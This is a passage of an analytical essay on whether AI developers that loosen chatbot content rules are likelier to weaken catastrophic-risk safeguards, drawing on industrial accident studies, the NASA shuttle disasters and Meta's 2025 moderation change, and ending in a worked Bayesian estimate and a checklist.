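Both kinds of rule would be most likely to loosen together if a rival with weaker safeguards took a large share of the market and departing customers blamed refusals in general. The company losing those customers would then have the same commercial reason to cut content rules and to narrow its classifiers. OpenAI could cite its clause about competitors as grounds for lowering its safeguards, if the clause's conditions were met. A large customer that insisted on any lawful use could have a similar effect, particularly if it wanted the same model that the public uses.

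Legal changes could strengthen or weaken this link. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, American developers would lose one of the few duties that apply to catastrophic risks and not to erotica. If Florida and California both won in court, the rulings would push OpenAI to be more cautious about both erotica and catastrophic risks, at least where children are concerned.

The two kinds of rule are more likely to change independently when different customers complain about each, or when a test result or an accident affects only one kind of risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had urgent reasons to isolate its test environments and monitor its agents, but no new reason to control its chatbot's tone. Three months later, it dropped most of its style rules and kept the wider monitoring.

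## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Safety engineers have long argued over a similar question, whether an organisation with many minor accidents is more likely to have a disaster. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) traces the dispute to Herbert Heinrich, who proposed in the 1930s that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. Later writers took this "safety triangle" to mean that small and large accidents have similar causes, so a company that prevents the small ones will also prevent many of the large ones. The common-cause hypothesis makes much the same assumption about a developer's rules on erotica and its safeguards against helping people make dangerous pathogens.

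### Injury rates at refineries, chemical plants and mines

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then appointed an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguishes personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had fallen. It took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence".

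The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion, so its finding doesn't prove that BP's misreading led to the deaths. But the US Chemical Safety Board did investigate the accident and reached a similar conclusion. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the board's finding that most attention had gone to the injury rate while the process safety programme had "serious deficiencies". The board later found that BP and its drilling contractor had the same preoccupation with injuries before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*.

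BP mistakenly inferred from its good results on small hazards that it was controlling the large ones, much as someone might trust a developer's biology safeguards because its chatbot refuses to swear. OpenAI's critics may be making the opposite mistake by inferring from laxity about small hazards that the company controls large ones badly. Both inferences depend on the two kinds of hazard rising and falling together.

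In "Linking OII and RMP*Info Data", Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) compared the rates of everyday injuries and illnesses at 1,086 American chemical sites with the sites' records of major accidents between 1996 and 2000. Sites that had suffered a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or major property damage had everyday injury rates 24 percent lower than other sites.

Differences between industries can make it look as if everyday injuries prevent explosions. Poultry processors have many injuries but few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and far more chemicals that can explode. Once Elliott and colleagues adjusted for how hazardous each site was, they found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and chemical accidents. Sites with very high injury rates may have had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but this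 could have been chance. Only 53 sites had an accident in the more serious group, so the study could also have missed a modest link. One of its researchers, Isadore Rosenthal, sat on the BP panel, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

Yorio and Moore had much more data, covering 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Each injury that cost a miner days of normal work was associated with 10 percent higher odds of a death at the same mine the following year. However, large mines have more injuries and more deaths. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked and other kinds of incident, the increase was only about 1 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Permanently disabling injuries predicted deaths better. Each one was associated with 6.63 times the odds of a death before the adjustment and 1.37 times after it.

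Incidents that hurt nobody also remained slightly predictive, each adding about 2 percent to the odds. About three-quarters of them were unplanned falls of rock, which could easily have killed someone. They may have been useful warnings because they involved the same danger as a fatal accident.

Smaller studies reach similar conclusions. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) examined a single hazard on Dutch railways, trains passing signals at danger, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* (Salminen, Saari and colleagues, 1992) compared 99 serious accidents of many kinds and found that the 20 fatal ones differed from the rest in type and causes. *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents* (Hale, 2001) concluded that the belief that major and minor accidents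 share causes is "only partly true" and can lead companies to misdirect their safety work.

A chatbot rule on erotica is more like a rule about wet floors than one about rock falls. The nearest AI equivalent to a rock fall that hits nobody is a lapse in a catastrophic-risk safeguard that no attacker exploits, such as the eleven months when Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors.

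### Tolerated departures at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger is a better precedent for the critics. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept it from escaping between sections of the booster rockets. Engineers studied the damage after each flight and tried to fix it, and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk. On 28 January 1986, NASA launched Challenger at 36°F, although engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

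The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process "the normalization of deviance", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She found that managers had consistently followed NASA's procedures, rather than knowingly breaking the rules as she had expected, and that each decision had made sense to the people who made it. NASA repeated the pattern with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

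NASA treated grave problems differently from minor ones. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that it always halted flights to correct a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay them to analyse ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. NASA wrongly put the O-rings in the second group. Even if the separate-treatment hypothesis is true, a developer can be strict about every danger it recognises and still misjudge which dangers are grave.

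The Challenger disaster doesn't make allowing erotica a warning sign, because NASA had tolerated damage to the same seals that later failed. The closest parallel would be a developer that makes one small exception after another to its cyber safeguards, justifying each because nothing went wrong after the last. Anthropic's rule that Fable 5 may look for flaws other models can already find could work this way, since every competitor's release permits another small step. Attacks are rare and hard to trace, so a developer might get even less warning than NASA did.

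Vaughan and the BP panel both studied organisations that had already had a disaster. We therefore cannot learn from their accounts how many organisations tolerate similar lapses and never have a disaster, and we need that number too to make an estimate.

### Meta's moderation change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech on Facebook and Instagram and try to remove fewer posts by mistake. The new approach treated minor violations differently from grave ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company would keep searching for illegal and high-severity violations but rely more on users to report the rest. Removals soon fell. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that in the first quarter Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the fewest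 since 2018.

Meta kept working on the gravest category, child sexual exploitation. In the last quarter of 2025 it sent more than 2.6 million reports of such exploitation to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This total is a poor measure of strictness because it also rises when there is more abuse to find. American platforms are also legally required to report such material once they know of it, so Meta was not entirely free to relax its approach.

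The line between minor and grave content was less clear in the middle cases. Meta said that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States and that violating content remained rare. But it acknowledged in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that its effort to reduce mistakes had increased violent and graphic content on Facebook. Threats to kill, which are more serious than matters of taste or tone, may have increased too. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a report that counted 7,600 threatening comments aimed at US lawmakers after the change, compared with 1,800 before it.

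A category can also have strict rules but weak enforcement. Fraud is illegal, so it should have been among Meta's priorities. Yet Horwitz and Tham of Reuters found internal documents showing that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95 percent certain that the advertisers were committing fraud. Meta charged likely scammers below that threshold higher rates. Some of these documents date from late 2024, so the January change did not cause the policy. Meta later reported removing 159 million scam ads in 2025.

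Meta's case moderately favours the separate-treatment hypothesis. The company relaxed many rules at once without abandoning the most serious category, but some of the harm went beyond offensive speech. Anyone who relied on its announcement would also have missed how it treated fraud.

### From evidence to a probability

Let H be the hypothesis that a developer will materially weaken a catastrophic-risk safeguard within two years of relaxing a content rule, and that better filtering does not explain the weakening. For a developer that relaxes no content rule, the two years start when the developer it is compared with relaxes one.

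Only changes to safeguards in use count towards H. A weakened written commitment is evidence for H, but does not by itself make H true. Anthropic's rewrite of its biology filter in August 2026 probably would not count, because the filter seems to have become more accurate. Its decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, about a year after it eased its political rules, is a borderline case. H also leaves out cases where a developer keeps its safeguards as they are while its models become more dangerous. That may be the greater risk, but it needs a separate estimate.

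Bayes' rule gives the probability of H after a new piece of evidence, E. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how common the evidence is when H is true with how common it is when H is false. In symbols:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

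The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence given that H is true.

All the inputs below are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that 30 percent of developers will weaken a safeguard in this way. Suppose also that 90 percent of those developers relax their content rules, and that 80 percent of the other developers do so too. Among 100 imaginary developers, the numbers would be:

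| | Relax content rules | Do not relax them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will weaken a safeguard | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Will not weaken one | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Of the 83 developers that relax their content rules, 27 will weaken a safeguard, or about 32.5 percent. The formula gives the same answer. Multiplying the old odds of 30/70, or 0.429, by the likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, gives new odds of 0.482. Dividing 0.482 by 1.482 converts these odds back into the same probability. Learning about the relaxed rule therefore raises the estimate from 30 percent to about 32.5 percent.

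The ratio is low because relaxing content rules is common even among developers that will not weaken a safeguard. If 80 percent of them relax their rules, the ratio cannot exceed 100/80, or 1.25, even if every developer that will weaken a safeguard relaxes its content rules first. The probability would then be at most 35 percent.

On these assumptions, strict content rules are more informative than relaxed ones. Of the 17 developers that relax nothing, only 3, or about 18 percent, will weaken a safeguard. But this figure is sensitive to the assumptions, and rises to about 24 percent if 85 percent of the developers that will weaken a safeguard relax their content rules, instead of 90 percent. Strict rules may also reflect censorship laws or crude filtering, so they are a poor reason to stop checking safeguards directly.

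Odds ratios like those in the mining study can make a relationship look more informative than it is. In the table, the odds of weakening a safeguard are 27 to 56 among developers that relax their rules and 3 to 14 among those that don't, a ratio of 2.25. But a reader who put the chance of a developer weakening a safeguard at 30 percent should raise it only to 33 percent on learning that the developer had relaxed its rules.

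### Changing the assumptions

A weakened written commitment would have a likelihood ratio of 3 if, for example, 60 percent of developers that will weaken a safeguard first weaken a written commitment, and 20 percent of other developers also weaken one. This evidence would raise the odds from 0.429 to 1.286, and the probability from 30 to about 56 percent.

The next table varies both the starting probability and the ratio. A ratio of 0.8 represents the trade-off hypothesis, under which relaxed content rules are slight evidence against loosened catastrophic-risk safeguards.

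| Starting probability | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.125 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 11% | 14% | 25% |
| 30% | 26% | 33% | 39% | 56% |
| 50% | 44% | 53% | 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 65% | 72% | 78% | 88% |

The starting probability matters more than the choice between ratios of 0.8 and 1.5. Two people who start at 10 and 50 percent will still disagree widely after hearing about a relaxed rule, whichever ratio they use. They would do better to discuss why their starting probabilities differ. For instance, someone who thinks the Fable 5.1 change was a material weakening has reason to start above 30 percent, because in their view a leading developer has already done what H describes.

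A ratio between 1 and 1.25 seems reasonable for an ordinary relaxation, such as permitting political opinions or swearing. Companies have loosened both content rules and cyber safeguards in response to customers' complaints, which supports a ratio above 1. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all relaxed content rules and strengthened biological safeguards in 2025, so the ratio is unlikely to be much higher.

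A more unusual relaxation could justify a higher ratio. One example is xAI's image tool, which people used to digitally undress real women and children. If 40 percent of developers that will weaken a safeguard would release such a tool, compared with 20 percent of those that won't, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise from 30 to 46 percent. These percentages are guesses, but few careful developers would release a tool like this.

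### Common errors

Behaviour that nearly every developer shows is weak evidence that any one of them is dangerous, whether it involves content rules or written commitments. At least six of the seven developers that had revised their safety frameworks by July 2026 had weakened something in them, so the mere fact that a developer weakened a commitment deserves a likelihood ratio close to 1. A ratio of 3 is plausible only for a rarer change, such as deleting, without explanation, a limit that a model has just exceeded.

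People also multiply ratios for events that are not independent. Suppose a developer drops three such limits in one revision. Multiplying 3 by 3 by 3 gives 27, which would raise the probability from 30 to 92 percent. But a developer that drops one limit is likely to drop others at the same time. The ratio for each further limit should therefore measure how much more likely a developer that will weaken its safeguards is to drop that limit than one that won't, given that both have already dropped the earlier ones. If that ratio is 1.2 for both the second and third limits, the combined ratio is 4.32 and the probability is 65 percent.

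When a company announces a relaxation and later shelves it, as OpenAI did with adult mode, the withdrawal is also evidence. Suppose that, among developers that announce such a plan, 30 percent of those that will weaken a safeguard later withdraw the plan, and 40 percent of the rest do too. The withdrawal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75. If the announcement had a ratio of 1.125, the two together lower the probability to about 27 percent, slightly below where it began. In OpenAI's case, the withdrawal's ratio should probably be closer to 1, because the company said that other work mattered to more users, a reason that has little to do with caution.

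### A checklist for the next relaxation

1. Find out whether the change reached users and whether the developer later reversed it. If it is only a plan, record it as a plan.
2. Check whether an earlier entry already covers the same decision.
3. Ask how many developers with good safeguards have done the same thing. If most have, the change can barely move the estimate.
4. Ask who could be hurt. Give more weight to a change that exposes people who never agreed to the risk, or that involves the same filter, staff or access rules as a catastrophic-risk safeguard.
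5. Read what the developer changed in its rules on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy at about the same time, and compare the old wording with the new.
6. Look for direct evidence about the safeguards: how many harmful requests the old and new filters catch, who has trusted access, and how capable the current model is. If good evidence of this kind exists, let it outweigh the content rule.
7. Write down the starting probability and both percentages before calculating. Then repeat the calculation with values that someone who disagrees would accept.
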